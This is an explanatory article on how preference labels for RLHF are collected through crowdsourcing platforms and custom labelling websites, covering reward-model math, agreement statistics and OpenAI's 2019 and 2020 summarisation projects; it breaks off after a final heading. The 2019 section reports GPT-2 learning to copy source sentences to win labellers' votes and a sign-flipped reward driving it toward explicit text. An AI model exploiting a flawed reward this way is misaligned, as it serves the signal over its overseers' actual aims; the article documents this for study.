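# Custom labelling websites and crowdsourcing platforms for collecting human preferences

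## What a labelling interface does and what a crowdsourcing platform supplies

Human preference data record which of several outputs from an AI system people judge to be best. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce more of what people chose. Labellers, also called annotators, raters or crowdworkers, are paid to make these judgements.

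A team that needs such judgements can post the task on a crowdsourcing marketplace, where anyone can offer small paid tasks to a large pool of workers. It can also buy labels from a labelling company, which recruits, manages and checks labellers for its clients. Or it can build a custom site, a labelling website that the team designs and runs itself. These routes overlap, because a custom site still needs labellers, who may well come from a marketplace or a labelling company.

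### Preference comparisons

In a preference comparison, a labeller reads a prompt and two or more responses, then marks the one they prefer. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, from his course on RLHF, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT. Such a task has no answer key, so people use preferences instead. Judging is also easier than writing. A person who could not write a good poem can often tell which of two is better.

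The labeller judges each answer relative to the other one shown. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the chosen answer need not be correct. Both answers may be wrong, and a model can still learn from which one is less wrong.

The labelling interface is the screen on which the labeller reads the outputs and records the judgement. Its designer decides how much of the conversation to show and what kinds of answer to accept. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". An eight-point scale, which Anthropic used in early work on Claude, has no midpoint. Developers commonly keep only which output won before training, but the scale still affects the result, because a labeller who would have marked a tie has to pick a winner on the eight-point scale. Lambert considers interface design more an art than a science, because researchers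 have seldom studied how small changes to the screen affect labellers' behaviour.

### From comparisons to scores

A language model in training produces far more outputs than labellers could ever read. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to take a prompt and an output and return a single number, a score that is meant to be higher for outputs labellers would prefer. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, then

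P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 for A gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training fits the reward model's scores to the labellers' choices. For each comparison, the scores imply a probability for the labeller's choice, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose the model scores A 1.39 higher than B, which implies an 80% probability that a labeller chooses A. The loss is then 0.22 for a label favouring A and 1.61 for a label favouring B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss over all labels. If 80 labellers in 100 choose A, the average is lowest when A's lead is 1.39, so the scores end up matching the proportions in the data.

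*From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on score differences. It stresses that only the difference matters, since adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no predicted choice. A score by itself therefore does not measure how good an answer is. Developers use the formula because it gives a simple loss, and using it does not require believing that human values really are a single number.

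The developer then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Whatever influenced the labels also influences the scores. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone and length among these influences, along with the labeller's culture and the interface the labeller used. A labelling team has to consider the last two, both of which a marketplace partly determines.

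### The parts of a crowdsourcing marketplace

Amazon launched Mechanical Turk in 2005, and it once had more than 500,000 workers, according to Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026). According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026), it closed permanently on September 30, 2026. Many labelling projects relied on it, so how it worked still matters for interpreting their results. Prolific, which recruits people for academic studies and AI work, remains open.

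Both sold a bundle of services, of which recruitment is the most visible. Prolific runs a closed pool. Its *Methodological Justification Pack* reports that the company invites 13% of the applicants on its waiting list and that 55% of those pass its entry procedure, so about 7 applicants in 100 get in. To get in, applicants have to show an identity document and record a live video of their face.

Crowdsourcing platforms also handle payment. On Mechanical Turk, the requester (Amazon's term for the customer) had 30 days to approve or reject a finished task, after which the platform approved it automatically. Requesters could also add bonuses. Prolific enforces minimum pay of $8 or £6 an hour.

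Approvals and rejections also affect workers' reputations. Prolific gives each worker a quality score that changes with researchers' decisions, and removes workers who collect too many rejections. Mechanical Turk displayed approval ratings, and an earlier edition of Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* lists "Master Workers" and other qualifications that requesters could use to narrow the pool. These reputations are only as reliable as the checking behind them, because automatic approval raises a worker's rating even when nobody has looked at the work.

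The marketplace also supplies a task page, so customers don't need to write any software. Prolific's *Task Builder* takes a file of items, distributes them among workers, and lets the customer set how many people judge each one. Its listed uses include pairwise comparison. Prolific's *What is the Task Builder tool?* lists only six response types, including multiple selection, free text and star ratings, all attached to material that the customer uploads beforehand. A task in which the labeller talks with a live model and then chooses between two replies does not fit this format.

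According to Prolific's *How can I contact participants?*, researchers must contact workers through the company's own messaging system, in plain text and without attachments, and may not ask for a personal e-mail address. A team can write to one worker or to everyone in a study, for example to clarify instructions while a task is running. It can also ask Prolific to switch on a shared inbox, where all team members can see and answer workers' questions.

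Finally, crowdsourcing platforms help check participants and their work. Prolific repeats its identity checks without warning and flags submissions completed much faster than the median. Customers can add attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them will get right. Prolific lets customers reject work after one failed attention check if the study takes under five minutes, but requires several failures for longer studies.

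These measures establish that a worker is a real person who is paying attention, but not that the worker can tell a sound summary from a misleading one. Prolific cites a 2022 comparison of five platforms by Peer and colleagues, in which only Prolific did well on attention, comprehension, honesty and reliability without extra filters. Prolific discloses that four of the five authors had ties to the company. The comparison also concerned online behavioural research, so it gives a labelling team little evidence about how well workers judge model outputs. To check that, the team has to write its own check items, which are tasks with an already accepted answer, and mix them in among the real ones.

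### Taking the bundle apart

A team can replace most of these parts one at a time, and the task page is the easiest to replace. Mechanical Turk showed every task inside a frame on its own website. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *How Mechanical Turk tasks are rendered* explains that the frame could hold either a page hosted by Amazon or a page on the requester's own server. The second arrangement worked as follows, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *ExternalQuestion*:

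1. The requester registered the web address of its page and the height of the frame.
2. When a worker opened the task, Mechanical Turk loaded that address and attached four values to it: codes for the assignment, the task and the worker, and the address to which the results should go.
3. If the worker was only previewing the task, a fixed placeholder stood in for the assignment code, so that the page could block an early submission.
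4. When the worker finished, a form on the page sent the answers back to Mechanical Turk together with the assignment code, and Mechanical Turk recorded them for the requester to review.

The requester controlled what the worker saw between opening the task and submitting it. The requester's page could fetch new replies from a model or time the worker's reading. The frame restricted some kinds of code, and the requester had to run a server that could handle the traffic. Some teams used ready-made software for this. The documentation of Potato, a labelling program that a team runs on its own server, describes the same procedure, though its developers now keep that page only to help people read archived studies.

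Prolific does not show the team's site in a frame. Instead, the team gives Prolific a link that takes workers to the site, with each worker's Prolific ID in the web address as the parameter PROLIFIC_PID. The site stores this ID with the worker's labels, which stay on the team's server. When the worker finishes, the site either sends them to a completion address or displays a code for them to paste into Prolific, which then marks the work as complete. Under Prolific's conditions, workers should not need to sign in and the site may not collect information that identifies them personally, so a site designed around user accounts has to accept the Prolific ID in place of a login. Clickworker, a marketplace that claims 8 million workers, still uses the older arrangement of showing the team's site in a frame, and Clickworker's *External Form (iframe)* advertises it as an alternative to Mechanical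 Turk.

A team can also keep its custom site and change who does the labelling. A labelling company can give its staff the site's address and pay them under its own contracts, while the team controls the screen and the instructions and sees each label as it arrives. Amazon's closure notice contains a small example of labelling software being separated from a workforce. Customers of SageMaker Ground Truth, Amazon's labelling software, can no longer choose Mechanical Turk workers for their labelling jobs.

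Communication with labellers is harder to separate from the crowdsourcing platform. Some teams want researchers and labellers to talk directly, for example in a shared chat room. Prolific requires all communication to go through its own system, which appears to rule out an outside chat room. A team that wants one therefore has to recruit elsewhere or make do with the shared inbox.

Claims that custom sites give better labels than marketplaces are hard to assess, because a team that leaves a marketplace for its own site often also starts picking its labellers by hand, talking to them every day and checking their work more closely. If the labels improve, the new interface may have contributed little to the improvement.

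### Measures of agreement

Most evidence about label quality takes the form of agreement. Researcher-labeller agreement is the share of comparisons on which a labeller and a researcher choose the same output. Inter-labeller agreement is the same share for two labellers. Both need a baseline, because someone who picks at random between two outputs will match anybody half the time. With k options the expected match is 1/k. Chance-corrected agreement rescales the raw share p so that guessing scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

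chance-corrected agreement = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A raw agreement of 60% becomes 0.20 after correction for chance when the labeller chooses between two outputs, and 0.47 when there are four. Raw percentages from tasks with different numbers of options are therefore not comparable, and readers can't interpret "60% agreement" without knowing how many options the labellers had.

Cohen's kappa uses the same formula but replaces 1/k with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller picks each option. Suppose two labellers sort outputs into "harmful" and "harmless", and each answers "harmless" 90% of the time. If they labelled independently at those rates, they would still agree on 82% of outputs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 85%, the formula with 1/k gives 0.70, while kappa gives 0.17. In preference comparisons the difference is usually small, provided the interface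 shuffles which output appears first, because each position then wins about half the time. The difference is larger when some answers are much more common than others, as when labellers rarely press a tie button.

Careful labellers can still have low agreement. If 70% of careful readers prefer output A and 30% prefer output B, each for good reasons, two such readers will agree 58% of the time, a chance-corrected score of 0.16. The fairest standard for a labeller is often how well researchers agree with each other on the same items. If two researchers agree on three comparisons in four, nobody should expect a labeller to agree with either of them on nine in ten.

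### Random error and shared bias

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating preference labels as ground truth, as one would the answers in a mathematics dataset. Labellers work under time pressure, with particular instructions and cultural backgrounds, and may prefer a confident answer that is wrong. Some of the resulting errors harm a reward model much more than others.

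Suppose 80% of careful labellers prefer A to B, but a random 20% of all labels are flipped because people click the wrong button or stop reading. A then gets 80% of the labels from its own supporters and 20% of those from B's supporters, so its share of all labels is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. A still wins, but its lead in the fitted scores drops from 1.39 to 0.75. This example is one case of the general formula that *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives for labellers who report the opposite of the Bradley-Terry choice at a fixed rate.

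Collecting more labels offsets most of the effect of these slips. With five labels on this pair, the majority favours A 81% of the time, compared with 94% if nobody slips. With twenty-five labels, it favours A 97% of the time despite the slips. A team that knows the flip rate can also recover the original strength of the preference, since (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.80. Both methods fail only as the flip rate nears one half, where the labels carry no information.

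Experiments with simulated labels give similar results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports training on 300,000 labels, 33.6% of them changed by noise. The scaling trend found with clean labels held, with a slightly looser fit. The authors suspect that the noise takes more samples to average out. A uniform flip rate is a simplification, because people make more mistakes when two items are close. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) built that pattern into its simulated errors to make them more realistic. Such errors do less harm than the uniform 20% rate implies, because they fall mainly on pairs whose options differ little.

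A bias that all labellers share has a different effect from random flips. Suppose that, in the pair on which careful labellers favour A by 80 to 20, B is longer and every labeller unwittingly gives the longer answer a bonus of 0.63 on the score scale. A's lead drops from 1.39 to 0.75, and 68% of the labels favour A, as with random flips. Nobody could tell the two situations apart from this pair alone, but they differ on pairs of equal merit, where random flips leave the labels at 50% and the length bonus gives the longer answer 65%. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of that 65% more precise. If the bonus were 2 instead of 0.63, only 35% of the labels on the original pair would favour A, and the reward model would learn that B is better.

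*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about biases that come from the state labellers are in when they judge, which people working under the same conditions may share. It predicts that the reward model will absorb such a shift and that further training of the language model will make it more visible. Its evidence that more data does not reliably help comes from supervised learning in general, so direct measurements on preference labels would strengthen the case. The arithmetic above holds regardless, as long as all the labellers share the bias.

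Shared bias can also raise inter-labeller agreement, and a team that tracked only agreement would mistake this for progress. On a pair of equal merit, two unbiased labellers agree half the time, but two who both have the bonus of 2 for length agree 79% of the time.

Researcher-labeller agreement can expose such a bias, provided the researchers do not share it. The measure is useful, and many of the projects that built their own sites rely heavily on it, but it covers only one meaning of quality. Labels might instead be good because they match the wishes of the people who will use the model, because the chosen answers are true, or because the language model trained on them performs better. Labels can meet one of these standards and fail another. Lambert considers it an open question whether labels made in a workplace carry over to end users, and whether disagreement among labellers is noise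 or information. People also dispute whose preferences the labels ought to express, and the InstructGPT and PRISM projects gave opposite answers. A team that trains its labellers until they match its researchers gets a reward model of the researchers' taste, which suits an experiment on a training method very well but is perhaps less suitable for a product for the general public.

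## OpenAI's 2019 experiment with labels collected through Scale AI

In 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model, on the choices of labellers who turned out not to share its researchers' idea of a good summary. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version with 774 million parameters on four tasks. Two were style tasks, in which the model continued a passage from a book either cheerfully or with vivid physical description. In the other two it summarised posts from Reddit, a discussion site, or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read", the label Reddit users put in front of a summary.

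The researchers bought their labels from Scale AI, a labelling company. They described each task to Scale in a few lines of instructions and added about 100 comparisons that they had labelled themselves. Each request then consisted of a prompt and four outputs, and Scale sent back the number of the output that a labeller had picked as the best. Showing four outputs makes better use of a labeller's time than showing two, because reading a long post takes the same effort however many summaries follow it. The reward model used the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four scores:

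P(labeller picks A) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B)) + exp(s(C)) + exp(s(D)))

If all four scores are equal, each output has a probability of 25%.

### How Scale checked its freelancers

Scale normally gave each task to several people and held finished batches back until it knew more about who had done them. OpenAI wanted each label back within 30 minutes, at about 5,000 labels an hour, which left no time for either precaution. According to Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week*, a company blog post from November 2019, each answer had to go straight to OpenAI after a single person had attempted the task. Scale therefore relied on check items and wrote software to produce them automatically:

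1. Scale taught the task to a small group of labellers whom it trusted.
2. Several of these people labelled the same set of outputs from the original GPT-2. If nearly all of them picked the same output, the item became a check item with that output as its accepted answer.
3. Once there were enough check items, Scale opened the project to freelancers, who received them mixed in with real tasks.
4. The software estimated each freelancer's reliability from the check items, and served more of them when it suspected a dip.
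5. Scale removed freelancers who did badly.

This procedure can catch someone who clicks at random, which was Scale's main aim, but it is less good at catching someone who applies the wrong standard. Items on which everybody agrees tend to be easy, and Scale acknowledged that its check items did not represent the whole task. The accepted answers also came from labellers, so a freelancer who shared a mistake with the trusted group would pass. OpenAI's own judgements played a smaller part. Every day, Scale had workers relabel a small sample that the researchers had already labelled, and an alert went off if the results were worse than they should be. Ziegler and colleagues also point out that the check items all came from the original GPT-2, so freelancers could increasingly tell them apart from the real tasks as training changed the model's writing.

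Scale caught one shortcut while the work was under way. In the descriptiveness task, the most descriptive of the four passages was very often also the longest, so freelancers could stay within Scale's quality threshold by always picking the longest passage, and they earned more that way than by reading. Scale noticed because an audit showed a dip in quality and the average time per task was falling. It then added check items in which the longest passage was wrong, though this remedy works only for shortcuts that somebody has already identified.

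### Labels for a model that keeps changing

OpenAI's deadline came from its training method. If labellers judge only outputs from the original GPT-2, the reward model learns to score only that kind of writing. As training changes how GPT-2 writes, the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its data. Researchers had already found in 2017, on simpler tasks, that training a reward model on a fixed set of labels could lead to "bizarre behavior", in a passage quoted by the blogger nostalgebraist in *on learning to summarize*. Ziegler and colleagues therefore collected labels online, with labellers judging new outputs as training continued.

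A schedule set how many labels the system needed at each point in training. By the halfway point, it needed three quarters of the labels it would collect after training began. Training paused if Scale had returned too few. The system kept at least 1,000 requests waiting at Scale and retrained the reward model 19 times at even intervals.

The experiment moved quickly, which left little time to catch bad labels. Scale AI wrote that it could guarantee never to return work from labellers who scored below its quality threshold on check items. Ziegler and colleagues report that, by the time Scale had identified a poor worker, some of that worker's labels might already have gone into the reward model. Both statements can be true, because a score on check items lags behind the work. A freelancer who works carefully all morning and starts guessing at noon keeps a passing score until enough check items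 have come up in the afternoon. Removing the bad labels later would improve the next version of the reward model, but GPT-2 would already have trained on scores from the old one. The researchers often discovered a fall in quality only after a training run had ended.

The benefit of collecting labels online, during training, depended on the task. For the two style tasks, 5,000 labels collected before training gave results about as good as 5,000 collected during it. For summaries, labellers preferred the model with online labels in 64% of comparisons on TL;DR and 65% on news, with 60,000 labels in each case. The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR without explaining the difference. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* warns that results vary considerably between training runs and that repeating runs with human labellers is expensive, so the advantage may be smaller than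 it looks.

The experiment also cannot show how much the fast turnaround reduced the labels' quality, because it included no labels that Scale had checked at its usual pace. OpenAI expected online collection to be crucial and asked for the same fast turnaround even in its offline experiments.

### Agreement between labellers and researchers

For 5% of the queries, OpenAI collected answers from five different labellers to measure inter-labeller agreement. For 100 of these queries, two of the researchers later added their own labels. The table gives the raw agreement Ziegler and colleagues report for two tasks, along with chance-corrected values for four options.

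| Who is compared | TL;DR, raw | TL;DR, corrected | Sentiment, raw | Sentiment, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 25% | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Two labellers | 46 ± 2% | 0.28 | 38 ± 2% | 0.17 |
| A researcher and a labeller | 38 ± 5% | 0.17 | 44 ± 5% | 0.25 |
| Two researchers | 61 ± 5% | 0.48 | 62 ± 5% | 0.49 |

The tasks were hard enough that even the researchers who had designed the experiment picked different summaries about two times in five. Labellers fell far short of this level of agreement on both tasks.

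On TL;DR, labellers agreed with each other eight percentage points more often than with the researchers. With only 100 queries, that gap is weak evidence by itself. The paper does not define its error margins, but five points is about one standard error for a share of 100 items, which would make the gap one and a half standard errors.

A simple model of carelessness assumes that labellers judge by the researchers' standard on a fraction q of items and guess on the rest. Corrected for chance, their agreement with a researcher is then q times the researchers' agreement with each other. Agreement between two labellers is q² times that figure, because both have to be paying attention. On TL;DR, q is a little over a third, so the model predicts that two labellers will agree on about 30% of items, but they agreed on 46%. On sentiment, q is about a half and the model predicts 35%, close to the actual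 38%. The people who labelled for sentiment thus appear to have applied the researchers' standard inattentively, while the people who labelled summaries seem to have shared a different standard.

The paper's main text says researchers and labellers agreed 46% of the time on TL;DR and 38% on sentiment, but the table gives these figures for agreement between pairs of labellers. The table is more detailed and probably correct. If its rows are swapped, however, the TL;DR figures are consistent with carelessness alone. The trained model's learned behaviour is better evidence of a separate standard.

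### A model that learned to copy

OpenAI had three labellers at a time compare the trained model's summaries with summaries written by people. A majority of the three preferred the model's summary for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. The researchers found this worrying, looked more closely and saw that the model was mostly copying. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a blog post about the experiment, 71% of the sentences in the model's Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries came word for word from the source. In the summaries written by people, the figures were about 1% and 3%.

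Copying does help accuracy, because a sentence lifted whole from an article is usually still true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a version of GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries. The GPT-2 version paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together. Under the instructions, labellers had to reject summaries containing information absent from the source. The instructions did not mention copying, so labellers who followed them would have rewarded a good deal of it.

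Accuracy does not explain why labellers also preferred the copies to human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI suspected that labellers were saving time. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is quick, and a labeller who selects whichever summary copies can get through many tasks in an hour. The company inferred this from the labellers' choices and reported no direct test, such as measuring the time they spent on each summary, but the choices fit the explanation well. Labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary on 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles. They also preferred those three sentences to the trained model's output, but less often, on 55% and 60% respectively.

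Scale's check items may have reinforced the preference for copied sentences. If the trusted labellers already had this preference, the accepted answers would have reflected it, and freelancers who read the summaries more thoughtfully would have risked failing the checks. Neither company reports whether this happened.

The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2 first on human-written summaries and then on the labellers' choices. This version suited their purpose better in one respect, because it reduced whole-sentence copying to 6% on TL;DR (Reddit posts) and 30% on news articles. It also scored higher than the copying model on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Labellers nevertheless preferred the copying model on 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. They had some reason for their choice, since the new version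 was less accurate than the copying model, with 11 of 30 Reddit summaries and 20 of 30 news summaries correct.

Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels had trained it. GPT-2 wrote better summaries than humans did if judged only by those people's votes. Taking the majority vote of three labellers did not solve this problem, since it cannot remove a preference that all three share.

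### Why OpenAI abandoned ratings from 1 to 10

An earlier version of the task asked labellers to rate each output from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice because it also records how much better one output is than another. But the researchers found ratings hard to check. Two good labellers could rank the outputs in the same order and still use different parts of the scale, so the team had to convert everyone's ratings to a common scale before comparing them. Ratings also bunched together. If most accepted answers are 7 or 8, a labeller who always enters one of those numbers looks reliable even without reading the outputs.

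Labeller drift was a third difficulty. As GPT-2 improved during training, labellers got used to better outputs and adjusted their ratings, so a 7 late in the run did not mean the same as a 7 at the beginning. A choice among four outputs avoids this problem, since a general rise in quality affects all four, but labellers can still gradually change what they look for.

### The night the reward changed sign

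While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward in one training run, so GPT-2 was trained to write whatever labellers liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for straying too far from the original GPT-2's writing, which kept the text fluent. Labellers had been instructed to treat sexually explicit passages as strongly negative, so GPT-2 soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening, a failure that any labeller would have noticed.

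The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They later wrote that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any assembly-line worker stop production, could have prevented this by letting any labeller halt the run. Labellers who can only choose among four outputs or give a rating have no way to report that the whole experiment has gone wrong.

### From continuous labelling to batches

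Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality had limited their results and that online collection, in which labels are gathered while the models train, had made it worse. They proposed working in batches instead. Each batch of labels would be collected on the current language model's outputs and used to train the reward model, which would then stay fixed while the language model trained. The next batch would use the improved model's outputs. This way, labellers still see fairly recent outputs, the labelling company has time to check their work, and bugs are easier to find because the parts of the system don't all run at once. They also suggested asking labellers to describe what is wrong with a summary instead of judging whether a factual error in one is worse than an omission in another, since two people may both recognise a fault but disagree about which fault is worst.

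*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenAI's next summarisation project, which collected labels in batches and put the researchers in direct contact with labellers. Batches later became ordinary commercial practice. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a typical contract for preference data might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the customer should expect to discard more of the early deliveries because of poor quality. OpenAI's online system in 2019 had no comparable stage for inspecting labels before training on them.

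The case for fresh labels has since become stronger. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) reports that an online method developed at Google DeepMind needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match an offline method with 200,000. The online method updated its models after every 64 choices and selected outputs that the reward model was uncertain about. However, a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made the choices in place of human labellers, so the experiment did not test whether people can judge carefully at that pace. With Scale's 30-minute turnaround, collecting 20,000 labels in groups of 64 would require about 310 waits, or six and a half days, not counting any extra time to check the work.

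## OpenAI's own labelling website of 2020

In 2019 OpenAI had sent requests to Scale AI and received numbers back. For its next summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues trained the labellers themselves, answered their questions in a chat room and had them work on a website that OpenAI had built. The labels matched the researchers' own judgement much more closely than those of 2019, which had led GPT-2 to copy sentences. Later projects compared their results with these. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, cites the 2020 agreement figures and describes a similarly close collaboration with labellers.

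The models, now with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, again summarised Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Labellers chose between two summaries at a time. OpenAI sent out the comparisons in large batches and retrained the reward model between batches on all the labels collected so far. It trained the first reward model on about 10,800 labels and the last on about 64,700.

### The website

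The labellers came from Upwork, a freelancing platform, and from two labelling companies, Scale AI and Lionbridge. OpenAI still used outside suppliers, but no longer used their screens or quality checks. Stiennon and colleagues explain that they built the site because they were hiring and training their own labellers instead of using a marketplace such as Mechanical Turk, and wanted everybody to use the same interface, which they could customise.

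Each labeller created a profile, so the researchers could assign different sets of comparisons to different people. The site had separate screens for recording a labeller's first interpretation of a summary, comparing two summaries, and rating a summary from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage of the important points and overall quality. Labellers could also explain their decisions in writing or raise concerns about a question. The researchers could easily move the answers into a central database for all the project's human data.

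The website's features were technically unremarkable, and a page inside Mechanical Turk's frame could have shown the same screens. But the space for comments filled a gap, because labellers in 2019 had no way to report a problem.

The labellers' comments helped explain a result that looked wrong. On average, labellers rated the first three sentences of a news article 6.23 out of 7 and the human-written summary 5.54. OpenAI had seen a similar preference in 2019 and suspected that labellers were choosing the opening sentences to save time. This time the researchers checked a sample of 143 judgements and found 20 in which a labeller had preferred the opening sentences by three points or more. The labellers' explanations for these made sense. Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article. The "summaries" in this dataset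 are highlights from the news sites, which editors often wrote for people who had already seen the headline, and the dataset leaves the headline out. This finding also slightly weakens OpenAI's suspicion about the 2019 votes on news articles.

### Reading the summary before the post

OpenAI judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. Labellers who have just read the post fill the gaps in a vague summary from memory without noticing, so the website showed them the two summaries first. They wrote down what each one seemed to mean, which the researchers called a "naive interpretation", and only then saw the post and compared the summaries.

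The documentation that Stiennon and colleagues published with their data includes a complete record of one such comparison. A Reddit user in the Netherlands had been in a car accident, believed that the other driver had been speeding, and wanted to know how to get an investigation. A summary by one of OpenAI's models said that the accident "caused me 2-3m damage", garbling a sentence about the car sliding two or three metres. The labeller noted, "Was the accident caused by driving fast." The user's own summary asked how to get an investigation into the damage, and the labeller noted, "Unclear what happened." After reading the post, the labeller chose the user's summary with a confidence of 8. The notes show something the choice alone does not, that neither summary would have given a stranger a clear picture.

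Stiennon and colleagues found this step helpful because it brought out ambiguities that a labeller might miss after reading the post. They did not report comparing labels made with and without the step, so its effect on the labels is unknown. The published notes are an imperfect record of first impressions because some are missing and labellers could edit them after seeing the post.

The confidence value came from a nine-point scale on which labellers marked how sure they were that one summary was better than the other. The researchers did not use it in training, so hesitant and confident choices counted equally. They used it to sort labels by reliability. For each labeller, they looked for the confidence value above which they expected that person's choices to match the researchers' own 80% of the time. One labeller might reach 80% at a 7, and another, who gave high values more readily,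 only at a 9. Setting a separate threshold for each person avoids much of the trouble OpenAI had had with ratings from 1 to 10. When choosing between reward models, the researchers tested them only on labels above these thresholds.

### Training, contact and dismissal

The researchers began by doing many comparisons themselves. They hired a few labellers to do the same ones, discussed the disagreements and then drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions list six qualities of a good summary in descending order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. They give no fixed rule for trading one quality off against another, which labellers are expected to learn from practice and from feedback on the website. They also include a worked comparison and a table that translates Reddit slang.

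New labellers then went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept the labellers who met minimum standards for speed and agreement with the researchers. In 2019, by contrast, the standard for Scale's check items had come from a trusted group of labellers.

Once the main work started, most comparisons went to a single labeller. About 10–20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers calculate how often labellers agreed with one another and show them where they differed. The researchers occasionally labelled comparisons too, to measure their agreement with each person. Labellers could ask questions in the shared chat room or during office hours, and sometimes a researcher held a video call with one labeller to discuss their disagreements. OpenAI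 kept good labellers for the whole project and dismissed the worst performers. These procedures became stricter as the project went on, so the earliest labels were checked less than the latest.

All labellers received an hourly wage regardless of how many comparisons they finished, so a shortcut like the one Scale caught in 2019 would not have increased their pay.

Labellers also used the chat room to discuss difficult comparisons among themselves. This carried a risk, because people who discuss hard cases tend to settle on common answers, which may differ from the researchers' answers. Inter-labeller agreement would rise whether or not they differed, so only a comparison with the researchers' own labels could reveal the problem.

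Stiennon and colleagues also monitored whether labellers' standards changed over time. Most batches contained some comparisons between a human-written summary and one from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries. Neither source changed, so if labellers began to prefer one more often than before, their standards had probably shifted. The rate stayed roughly constant, within noise, which suggests there was no general shift. But the check covers only one kind of pair, so it could miss a change in how labellers judged a fault that only the newer models committed.

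### Who the labellers were

The project had about 80 contractors, according to OpenAI's announcement. Twenty-one of them, about a quarter, answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. Thirteen were women and eight were men, 14 were under 40, and 18 had at least an undergraduate degree. Of those who gave a nationality, 45% were American and 30% Filipino, with one person each from South Africa, Serbia, Britain, Turkey and India. Nobody knows whether the contractors who didn't answer were similar.

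The labellers' backgrounds could matter even for summarising, since about two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and readers may disagree about which details of such a story are essential. But the project set out to represent only the researchers' preferences. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and they hired labellers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. They advise against using researchers' labels as the standard where people disagree about how a model should behave, and recommend instead hiring labellers from the groups the model will affect.

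### How often labellers and researchers agreed

The main agreement figures are for pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline, because the researchers had labelled more of these than of any other kind. Labellers chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time (±2), and two researchers chose the same summary 73% of the time (±4), with margins of one standard error. The four-point difference is smaller than its standard error, so labellers agreed with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

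Agreement ranged from about 65% for the weakest labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the best labellers on the easiest. Two summaries from the same trained model were hard to compare, while a human-written summary and one from the supervised baseline were easy. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that researcher-labeller agreement averaged 73% (±3) across all the labels used to train the reward model. This figure describes the training data better than the 77% that later accounts usually quote. All these percentages exclude comparisons in which either person expressed indifference, and they would presumably be lower if people had had to choose.

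Researchers who had discussed a comparison with each other agreed about 95% of the time, so much of the usual disagreement did not come from fixed differences in taste. One person had perhaps missed a detail that the other could point out. One researcher may also have given way to the other, and agreement reached by talking is not independent evidence that the answer is right. Still, given this figure, video calls about disagreements might have been worth the researchers' time.

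Some comparisons are so hard that labellers disagree even when they read carefully. Stiennon and colleagues give an example, chosen for its difficulty, about a woman who is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14. One summary covers both her worry about the dresses and her trouble with the bridal party, but includes doubts that she never quite states. The other is entirely accurate but mentions only her fear of turning into "a blubbering baby" and offending her mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one.

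### Why discarding weak labels did not help

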